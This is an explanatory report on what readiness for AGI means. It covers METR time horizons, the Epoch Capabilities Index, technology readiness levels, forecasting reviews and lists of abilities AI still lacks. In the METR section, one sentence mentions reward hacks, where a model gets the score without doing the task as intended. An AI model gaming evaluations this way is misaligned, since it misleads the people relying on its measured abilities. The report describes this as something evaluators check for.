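# What it means to be ready for AGI: trend lines, named challenges and pillars

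## Two meanings of being ready for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Several companies have said they intend to build it, and some of their staff have worked full time on whether anyone is ready for it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had a Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, Miles Brundage, and an AGI Readiness team. On 23 October 2024, Brundage announced that he was leaving after more than six years and that OpenAI was breaking up the team.

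Obsolete's *End of an Era*, a newsletter article on the departure, gives Brundage's rough definition of being ready for AGI, which is being ready to "safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems". By that standard, he wrote, "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" (frontier labs are the companies building the most capable AI models of their day), and the world was not ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial.

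Brundage added that whether OpenAI and everyone else are "on track to be ready" when the time comes is a different question, a qualification that ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* quotes in full. Readiness describes a lab's condition at a given date, while being on track depends on how fast its preparations and the technology are moving. A lab could therefore be unready in 2024 and still finish its preparations before the systems arrive. Brundage didn't say whether anyone was on track, only that the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him in AI policy for the rest of his career. Hardly anyone is ready for a technology years before it arrives, so the verdict that made the headlines is the weaker of his two statements. Whether labs are on track matters more in practice, and answering that requires a forecast.

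The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on the company's capacity to handle increasingly powerful AI and on the world's readiness to manage it, according to NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*. Brundage's remit had shrunk over the years, according to Meyer (2024) in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. He had once worked on safety testing methods and current governance questions, but by the end he dealt only with a possible superhuman AGI. When OpenAI disbanded the team, its economists went to Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, and the other members went to various teams. Brundage helped hand some of the projects to a Mission Alignment team that a colleague was setting up.

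Five months earlier, OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on technical ways to steer systems much smarter than people. Obsolete took Brundage's departure as one more sign that the old OpenAI was dead, but Brundage himself said that he wanted independence and more freedom to publish, and that he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought the company needed to do. OpenAI offered to support his later work with funding, computing credits and early access to models. These moves left OpenAI without the team that had looked at the company and the outside world together, but they don't show that the work itself stopped. Brundage is now the founding executive director of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, according to Lawfare's *Miles Brundage*.

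### Capability readiness and preparedness

Brundage was talking about the readiness of people and institutions. Engineers who call a technology ready usually mean the technology itself, and much of the debate about AGI uses the word in this sense, to ask whether today's AI systems have reached AGI. This report uses *capability readiness* for whether AI systems have the abilities that a given definition of AGI requires, and *preparedness* for whether developers, governments and societies can develop, deploy and govern AGI safely.

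A good result for a system's ability can be bad news for the world's preparedness. A month before Brundage left, OpenAI published test results for a model named o1. METR's *AGI*, an overview by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws on those results to report that raters preferred AI-written instructions for making chemical and biological weapons to plans by experts with doctorates 72% of the time. On a test of ability, that is a pass at expert level. Preparedness depends on other questions, such as who can access the model, whether its safeguards hold against a determined user, and whether anyone checks orders for dangerous materials. If the answers are poor, the world is unprepared, and the system's success exposes this. A plan on paper is a long way from a weapon, and METR notes that similar abilities also advance medical research. But further testing of the model would not settle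 whether the world can cope with it.

### What the definitions of AGI leave open

Both questions depend on what AGI is, and definitions vary. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", though the company has since used the term in other ways. Paid work is a fairly concrete standard, but the definition leaves open whether manual work counts, whether "most" refers to the number of jobs or their value, and whether the humans are average workers or the best in their trade. It also requires autonomy, so a model that did excellent work only under close human direction would not qualify.

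*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes AGI as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Under this definition, AI only has to match humans, and it doesn't have to do manual work, act autonomously or make money. The definition leaves open which tasks are cognitive, how many count as "most" and which humans set the standard. METR settles some of these questions with a stricter definition, under which AI must be able to take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complex projects that last months.

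These differences matter because one definition of AGI may come true long before another. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that it is no longer plausible to expect them all to come true at about the same time, because AI's abilities are far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. She points out that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others put it a decade or more away. Brundage made a related complaint, calling AGI an "overloaded phrase" that suggests a more binary way of thinking than makes sense, as Futurism's *The world is also not ready* reports. His own definition of readiness accordingly refers to "increasingly capable" systems and has no end point.

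A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A *benchmark* lets researchers compare models on a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for instance several hundred mathematics problems with known answers. *Superintelligence* lies beyond AGI, and its definitions differ too. Fortune (2024) describes it as AI "more capable than the collective intelligence of all humans combined", while METR requires only that it surpass every skilled human at intellectual tasks.

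Developers train frontier models in two main stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing, and by doing so picks up language, facts and some patterns of reasoning. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

### Technology readiness levels as a model

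Engineering has a much older and more complete definition of readiness. A NASA researcher devised the first readiness scale in 1974. The current version has nine technology readiness levels (TRLs), and NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* lists the documents a project must produce to claim each one. A peer-reviewed publication is enough for level 1, where scientists have only observed the basic principles. Level 4 requires laboratory test results that agree with the predictions, and level 7 requires results from a prototype in the real operating environment. Level 9 requires records showing that the technology has worked in an actual mission.

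GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), a handbook from the office that audits US government programmes for Congress, explains how to judge when a technology is ready enough, which the scale alone does not define. Assessors first identify the critical technologies, which are those that are new or used in a new way and that the larger system cannot do without. They then check the test evidence for each and assign it a level. A technology should normally reach level 6, and preferably 7, before a programme starts developing a product. The assessors should be independent of the programme. *Technology Readiness Assessment*, a guide for large engineering projects, similarly requires a minimum score for each critical technology at every major decision, and a review team from outside the project determines the score.

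A complete definition of readiness therefore needs a thing to assess, a kind of evidence, a threshold and a judge. GAO insists on an outside judge because its auditors found that programme managers may accept immature technology when its promised performance helps them win funding. The US Army's Future Combat Systems had spent five years and $12 billion, about half its schedule and budget, when GAO reported that 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature. The programme was cancelled in 2011. In an older comparison, the Comanche helicopter began with components at levels 3 to 5 and ran 101% over budget, whereas a Hughes satellite whose new solar array started at level 6 had no overrun. These are only a few cases, and GAO says the Comanche had other problems besides immature technology, but they suggest that an early, independent look at the evidence can prevent expensive surprises.

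Few statements about AGI have all four parts, but a promise in OpenAI's charter comes fairly close. OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shares its values and concern for safety and nears AGI first. The table compares this promise and Brundage's verdict with the engineering model.

| | Technology readiness levels | The promise in OpenAI's charter | Brundage's verdict of 2024 |
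|---|---|---|---|
| Thing assessed | Each critical technology in a programme | A rival project: its nearness to AGI, its values and its caution | Frontier labs and the world |
| Evidence | Documented tests in increasingly realistic settings | Unspecified | No common measure |
| Threshold | Level 6, preferably 7, before product development | Typically "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" | Safe, secure and beneficial development, deployment and governance, with no level stated |
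| Judge | An independent team | Unspecified; details to follow case by case | Brundage himself |

In a later statement of principles, OpenAI expects periods in which it must work with governments and other developers and can proceed only once they have "sufficiently solved" serious safety problems. The threshold for proceeding therefore depends on what counts as "sufficiently" solved.

The engineering scale is harder to apply to AI than the table suggests. Its designers had predictable hardware and software in mind, but an AI system can behave well in every test and then fail on inputs unlike its training data. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, a paper on military systems, Browne and Bailey (2025) point out that even a model at level 7 could fail this way. They propose five further gates. Three concern the system: whether it does what its commanders intend,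 whether tests justify confidence in it, and whether its data are good enough. The other two, governance and human readiness, concern the organisation around it. They note that an advanced targeting assistant is useless if its operators lack training or ignore its advice.

Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, describe case studies in which commercial products at level 9 of the old scale scored as low as level 1 on a five-gate framework of this kind. These were narrow tools, and Browne and Bailey explicitly leave AGI aside, so the finding is at most an analogy. It does show that a verdict of "ready" can depend heavily on what is assessed.

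Drawing on earlier work for the European Commission, Vasquez and colleagues argue that a claim of readiness has no clear meaning until someone specifies how general the technology is supposed to be. A program that reads one type of medical scan could be at level 9 while a general medical assistant is still basic research. AGI is the extreme case, because generality is what is being assessed. Ratings also go out of date, and AI changes quickly. Experts whom GAO consulted said a rating lasts one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes.

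### Three ways to supply the evidence

Researchers and labs have tried to provide evidence of readiness for AGI in three ways. One is a *trend line*, which tracks a measure of AI capability over time and extends it forward. The measure might be a combined score on many benchmarks or the length of task that a model can complete. Trend lines suit Brundage's question about being on track because they produce dates, but someone still has to choose which point on the scale counts as AGI.

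A *named challenge* is a specific unsolved problem on a list of what must be solved before AGI is achieved, or before it is safe. Some lists cover abilities that AI lacks, like the tasks on which Brundage later made a bet with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Others cover open problems in safety research. If each problem is worded carefully, it is clear whether it has been solved. The main weakness of this approach is that a list may omit the problem that turns out to matter most.

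Other researchers divide general intelligence or preparedness into *pillars*, a small set of components that together make up the whole. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which presents one early scheme for AI systems, grades how well a system performs (depth) and over how wide a range (breadth). Pillars can reveal a weakness that a single trend line would hide, but researchers must choose a rule for combining the grades. Vasquez and colleagues let a known weakness in any one dimension cap the overall level, so a project with excellent experiments but doubtful rights to its data rates poorly, even though it could rate well if the grades were averaged.

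## Extending capability trend lines to a chosen threshold

Forecasters can use a trend line to reach a prediction like "AGI by 2029". They choose a measure of capability, fit a line to the scores of past models, and extend the line beyond the newest one. They then choose the level that counts as AGI and predict the date when the line will reach it. Researchers argue at length about the first three steps, which involve data and statistics. More test results will not settle the choice of level, because it is a decision about what AGI means.

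### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure is METR's task-completion *time horizon*, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It describes a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. The latest version of the paper adds "Software" before "Tasks" in the title, which fits because most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

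The researchers assembled 170 tasks, from steps that take a person seconds to projects that take many hours. They hired professionals to do the tasks and used the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as each task's length. Where they had no reliable human time, they used an expert's estimate. AI agents then attempted the same tasks. An agent is a model plus a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work from step to step. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent now gets six runs per task, and reviewers look for *reward hacks*, runs in which the model got the score without doing the task as intended.

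For each agent, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. The predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a task is as long as h, the ratio t/h is 1 and the chance of success is 50%. Suppose h is one hour and β is 1. The agent then has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task, because each fourfold increase in length divides the odds of success by four. The curve depends on ratios of lengths, so it is logistic in the logarithm of task length. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not the time an agent can run unattended, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

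The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic vertical axis, where a constant doubling time appears as a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found a straight line, with horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. They also tried linear and hyperbolic growth, but both fitted the data much worse.

The recent pace of progress is less certain than the long-run pace. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but for models released since 2023 it dropped from 165 days to 131, just inside the old estimate's error range of 129 to 211 days. The models were largely the same, so the change in tasks alone raised the apparent speed of recent progress by about a quarter.

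METR published its newest estimates on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, puts the new doubling time at about 3.6 months. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week.

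### From a doubling time to a date

To turn a doubling time into a date, a forecaster counts the doublings between today's level and the threshold. In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of roughly one hour. METR's paper used a working month, or 167 hours, as its threshold. Since 2 to the power of 7.4 is about 167, the gap was 7.4 doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, the trend line reaches a working month after 52 months, in July 2029. If each takes four months, it does so after 30 months, in September 2027.

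Enough time has passed to compare both lines with what happened. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, quotes the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in a note for METR (2026). Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the figure for that model's successor. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Seven-month line | Four-month line | METR's estimate |
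|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.2 hours | 4 hours | 4.8 hours (1.8 to 20.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3 hours | 7 hours | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| GPT-6 Astra (November 2026 update) | 7 hours | 32 hours | about a work week |

Progress has run slightly ahead of the fast line. If a work week is 40 hours, horizons doubled 5.3 times in about 20 months, or once every 3.8 months. A working month is about two doublings away. At METR's latest pace, models would reach it in the summer of 2027. If doublings slowed to seven months again, they would reach it in early 2028. The paper's extrapolation of the long-run trend gave 2030.

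Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had a similar experience. In January 2026 she predicted what the longest time horizon would be at the end of the year. She started from the long-run trend and raised her forecast to allow for a possible speed-up. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40 hours. By early March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. The November estimate is at about the top of her range, with a month of the year left.

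Large errors in the measured horizons have little effect on these dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 up or down, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Such an error shifts the trend line without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so if horizons double every four months, it moves the forecast by about five months. METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would change the slope, and the reanalysis could not rule this out.

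A bigger risk is that the trend line will bend. A true AGI could in principle finish a task of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. Kwa considers this a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, but there is little data on how sharply it will accelerate. In a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, changing one parameter for this acceleration can move the predicted date of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

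A system with a time horizon of one working month on software tasks is not AGI under any of the usual definitions. Horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but Kwa reports that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR found similar growth rates across domains, so a forecaster could treat this gap as a delay. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which take 21 to 27 months if horizons double every four months and more than three years if they double every seven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of around two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen, though a definition limited to cognitive tasks might exclude that. Someone who says AGI must handle most cognitive tasks has to decide which of these trend lines to extend.

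### Whether the tasks can still measure the newest models

Fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes. If a model solves nearly every task, there is little data on where its success rate starts to fall, so the estimate becomes very imprecise. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

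The next month, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR concluded, partly from a small amount of evidence that Anthropic supplied, that the results were consistent with the existing trend. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again combined its own tests with information from Anthropic, using the company's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of its researchers. It judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. By then, outside evaluators were relying partly on the developer for information about its model's capabilities, which falls short of the independent evidence that engineering assessments require.

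With the November suite, METR can again estimate the time horizons of the newest public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the originals, along with more open-ended ones. But timing several professionals on a week of work is expensive, and the longer a task is, the more likely its length is an estimate. The work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra is good evidence that horizons are still rising fast, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish a true value of 30 hours from one of 60.

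### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Every benchmark wears out in this way, so the research organisation Epoch AI combines many of them on one scale. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows this formula:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ turns α(C − D) into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model two units above the benchmark should score 88% and a model one unit below it 27%. A steeper slope separates models of similar ability more clearly, but over a narrower range of abilities.

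Epoch estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce models' actual scores. Overlapping results are enough to compare two models that haven't taken the same test, just as chess players who have never met can be compared if they have played some of the same opponents. The index can therefore follow progress from old benchmarks that every new model passes to new ones that old models would have failed completely.

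The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding ten to every C and every D leaves all the predicted scores the same. So does doubling every C and D while halving the slopes. Epoch therefore has to choose the zero and the unit by convention, and it has changed them before. GPT-5 scored 2.7 when the index began and scores 150 today, though the model is the same. Because the zero is a convention, a score of 165 doesn't mean that a model is 10% more capable than GPT-5.

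An Epoch data insight of September 2026 found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 11 November, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record a few days later.

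If the ECI score is 174 in November 2026 and rises by 14 points a year, it reaches a threshold S after (S − 174)/14 years. A threshold of 180 gives April 2027, 200 gives September 2028, and 250 gives the spring of 2032. The calculation works equally well for all three, but nothing on the scale marks any of these scores as AGI. A working month means something outside METR's tests, whereas an ECI score has meaning only relative to other models' scores. One could try to place people on the index by having them take the benchmarks, but specialists would do very well in their own fields and badly elsewhere, so someone would still have to decide which people to use.

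Hong's study is a rough outside check on the threshold. Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. If AGI has to be able to do an analyst's job, a threshold of 174 is too low, though we can't tell from this test by how much.

The pace may not hold either. A study by Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in these fields, which makes them easy targets for reinforcement learning, so the acceleration may not extend to other work. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the speed-up on the AECI, the benchmark index Anthropic uses to track its models, but had no decisive evidence. If the pace of the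 ECI doubled, the date for a score of 200 would move from September 2028 to October 2027.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that if AI speeds up AI research and the resulting models speed it up again, what she calls a "naive" extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The conclusion depends on whether this feedback loop occurs. A single year of faster progress could reflect compounding growth or a one-off jump from a new training method.

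### Whether capability has a vertical axis

Calculations like these assume that equal steps up the axis are equal amounts of progress. Temperature works like this, since going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. A scale with this property is called an *interval scale*, and there is a serious argument that no such scale exists for general AI capability. A test can rank people well but give little information about how far apart they are. If one pupil gets six out of ten in a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it doesn't follow that the first is 50% better.

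On the ECI, the distances between models come from the logistic curve, which Epoch assumes by convention. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. The broad picture would change little, because even the models' ranks alone correlate at about 0.97 with their scores. The more troubling problem is that people design benchmarks to separate the models of their day. If models improved more slowly while new benchmarks covered narrower and narrower ranges of ability, the two changes could cancel out and leave a steady line. Statistical analysis can separate them only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and slope.

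An hour of human work does not correspond to a fixed amount of AI ability. On a linear axis, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from about five hours to twelve, was larger than all the progress before it. On METR's doubling axis, it was a little over one doubling. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared human time with difficulty for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the lower range quickly partly because of the scale. Current horizons are well above that range, where METR's assumption fits better.

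Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text. Its units are precise, but it has the same problem, because nobody knows how much ability a given drop in loss represents.

The objection weakens claims about speed more than predicted dates. Changing the scale does not change the day when a model first completes month-long tasks half the time. To predict that day, a forecaster needs a scale on which past progress was regular and some reason to expect it to continue. Kwa defends METR's work on roughly these grounds, arguing that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even noisy measurements determine the slope. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project calls METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". These defences do not extend to the claim that progress has become 1.9 times faster,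 because that claim compares two slopes, and a different scale could increase, reduce or eliminate the apparent speed-up.

### Fifty per cent and higher reliability

Few employers would keep someone who failed at half of their assignments. The formula for the curve gives the horizon at any other success rate p, as METR (2026) shows:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Assuming a β of 1 for simplicity, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of 10 hours, a 98% horizon of 49 minutes and a 99% horizon of 24 minutes. Kwa says that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% reliability or more, especially where mistakes are serious and hard to detect. So a model that can do "a week of work" might be dependable only on tasks that take less than an hour.

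The last two figures illustrate how the formula behaves and are not measurements. According to Kwa, measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

METR replies that horizons at 50% and 80% have grown at very similar rates, so those at higher levels probably do too. A stricter standard would then delay the date without changing the trend. In the example, raising the 98% horizon from 49 minutes to 40 hours takes 5.6 doublings, or 20 months at METR's latest pace. But the reply is weaker than it looks, because the curve has only two parameters and, as Kwa acknowledges, the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate. Some of the agreement between the trends comes from the shape of the curve.

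The 50% figure also doesn't show how failures are distributed. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who can't tell these groups apart has to check everything, but one who learned to recognise the first group could rely on the model for those tasks, so an average of 50% can understate its usefulness.

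People fail at long tasks too, so one alternative is to define a model's horizon as the task length at which it becomes less reliable than a human. This horizon is extremely sensitive to how well the humans did. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gets that figure, about 845,000 years, for Claude Opus 4.5 by using METR's human results as they stand. But METR's contractors had limited incentives to finish, and if well-motivated people would do twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon shrinks to 35.9 minutes. The estimated date for human-level reliability is again much less sensitive, moving only from early to late 2026.

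Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, wants researchers to measure reliability separately from capability. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra, he said he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would solve the reliability problem. Cotra asked whether he would change his mind if an agent could reliably handle shopping or plan a wedding but was too slow and expensive to sell. He said that would be "super convincing", because he expected the cost to fall quickly.

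### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people, partly stated goals and unwritten knowledge. METR compares its human times with those of a new hire or a freelancer, because someone who already knew the project would be faster. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. Kwa also points to a selection effect. Any task that a program can grade can also be used for training, so laboratories may have trained their models on very similar problems.

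The November update tested this directly with tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the broader tests and was not surprised by the results.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend line with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. He converts ECI scores into METR horizons and extends them to September 2026, which gives 26.7 hours at 80% success. OpenAI's central estimate for its own research work is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9 minutes, so the extrapolated horizon is 133 and 177 times as long. When he compares the same models on both measures, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.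 Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations had predicted.

The gap is large enough that it would remain after considerable correction, but the comparison has weaknesses. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, which come from a conversion between two indices. Naam himself discusses three objections: the ECI may be a poor basis for the conversion, Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. People also choose which tasks to give the models. If researchers give better models harder tasks, an internal horizon may stay flat while the models improve. Cotra describes a similar problem with counting the share of software issues on GitHub that AI resolves. Once AI can handle one kind of issue, people use it for all issues of that kind, and the issues that remain are the ones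 it can't resolve.

The disagreement is partly about what the trend line is for. METR's horizon greatly overstates how much of a job a company can automate today, as METR has said. It has been a good measure of how fast models are improving at checkable software work, which may be the work that matters most if the concern is AI that speeds up AI research. It cannot show whether the improvement carries over to work that is harder to check.

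Cotra and Narayanan did agree on evidence that would help. Cotra imagined having complete access to an AI company's internal records and finding that AI systems were leading teams and handling large sums of money. Narayanan said this would substantially change his views. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came closer to such access than any benchmark could. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR thought much of the redacted material could be interpreted in several ways.

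### The 2026 review of AGI forecasting

Trend lines are one of several ways to forecast AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, reviews them alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Language models drafted most of the text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Forecasts from all these methods had shifted towards earlier dates. The researchers take this agreement as a sign that something real is happening, but they warn that all the methods have serious limitations. They also note that hardly any AGI forecasts have come due, so nobody can check the forecasters' record.

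The review also shows how much the choice of threshold matters. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The dates are 69 years apart because the second milestone also requires businesses to adopt the technology. By comparison, the date in the worked example above moves by 22 months depending on whether horizons double every four months or every seven. Definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since people who share a definition, an employer and the same data still disagree widely.

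Sarma and colleagues conclude that planners should prepare for several possible futures rather than look for the single most likely date, as defence planners do for wars they consider unlikely. They want governments to agree in advance on observable events that would force a rethink, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own or carrying out more than half of AI research. To watch for such events, they prefer several imperfect indicators to one definitive measure, and propose tracking time horizons, results on private benchmarks that developers can't train on, and AI researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. They consider annual reports too slow if AGI might arrive in the late 2020s.

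The first of these events may be close. Two working weeks is double the horizon METR reported in November 2026, so at the latest pace a model would reach it around March 2027. That horizon assumes a 50% success rate on software tasks with checkable answers, and a government that used this trigger would have to say whether that was enough. In June 2026 METR thought Claude Mythos 5 probably unable to "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects that last several weeks, and by that standard a 50% horizon of two weeks would not count. The second event is harder to observe from outside. The companies have the best evidence of how much of their research AI does, but each has commercial reasons to keep the figures private, so the review suggests shared reporting standards.

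## Lists of abilities that AI still lacks

Besides using trend lines to track how far AI has come, we can judge capability readiness by listing the abilities AI still lacks and calling it ready when none remain. An ability still on the list is fairly strong evidence that AI isn't AGI yet, provided AGI requires that ability. An empty list is weaker evidence that AI is ready, because the list may have left out something essential, and a system may pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to detect.

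### Six unsolved research problems

One sceptic of near-term AGI named six problems in basic AI research and argued that reaching AGI will take as long as solving them all. One is hierarchical planning, which means handling tasks nested inside other tasks. Making a sandwich, for example, includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen. Another is continual learning, which means that a system keeps learning after its release, as people do throughout their lives, instead of stopping when training ends. A third is learning from video, which is difficult because a single pixel means almost nothing, while text comes in distinct units that a model can predict one at a time.

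The other three problems concern how well learning works. Data efficiency is learning from few examples. AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, imitated 971,000 human games and then played itself for 60,000 years of game time to reach the level of the best players. Generalisation is coping with things unlike the training data. A system can do many things without generalising well. For example, one that has learned 57 Atari games may fail at the 58th. Reliability is getting a task right nearly every time. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that if language models turned out to be an economic disappointment, he would guess that unreliability was the reason.

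The sceptic claimed that large language models had made no progress on any of the six problems, and thought AGI very unlikely within five to ten years. The sceptic also distrusted benchmarks and preferred to follow the research on each problem and judge it qualitatively, arguing that people should understand a thing before they measure it. That is reasonable advice for a young science, but it makes the list hard to use. Without an agreed test, nobody can say which result would take generalisation off the list. The claim of no progress is much easier to check, because a clear advance on any of the problems would refute it.

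### Ordinary engineering or a breakthrough

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, reached a far more optimistic conclusion from a partly similar list. They started from a ten-component definition of AGI that Khoja had helped write, and looked only at the components where GPT-4 and GPT-5 lost points. They sorted the gaps by the size of the advance each would need. "Business-as-usual" work is incremental research and engineering. A "standard breakthrough" is comparable to OpenAI's first reasoning models of 2024, and a "paradigm shift" is comparable to the pretrained Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

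They expected ordinary engineering to close nearly every gap, often because some developer had already done better. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts taken without internet access, but Anthropic's models made things up far less often. In audio, a startup called Sesame AI had better voice models than the largest companies did, which suggests those companies had other priorities.

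Khoja and Hiscott considered visual processing and continual learning the biggest remaining challenges. Poor vision lowers a model's score on several components at once. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test made of visual patterns, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the problems as text. An engineer also found that enlarging a logic puzzle without changing its logic made models do much worse. The models' apparent weakness in reasoning was therefore probably due to poor perception.

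But visual scores were rising quickly. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's models went from 43.8% in May 2024 to 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. Khoja and Hiscott therefore thought that vision needed no breakthrough. They had no similar trend to cite for how well models understand the behavior of physical objects. On IntPhys 2, where models judge whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models barely beat chance, though Khoja and Hiscott said they would not be surprised by large improvements.

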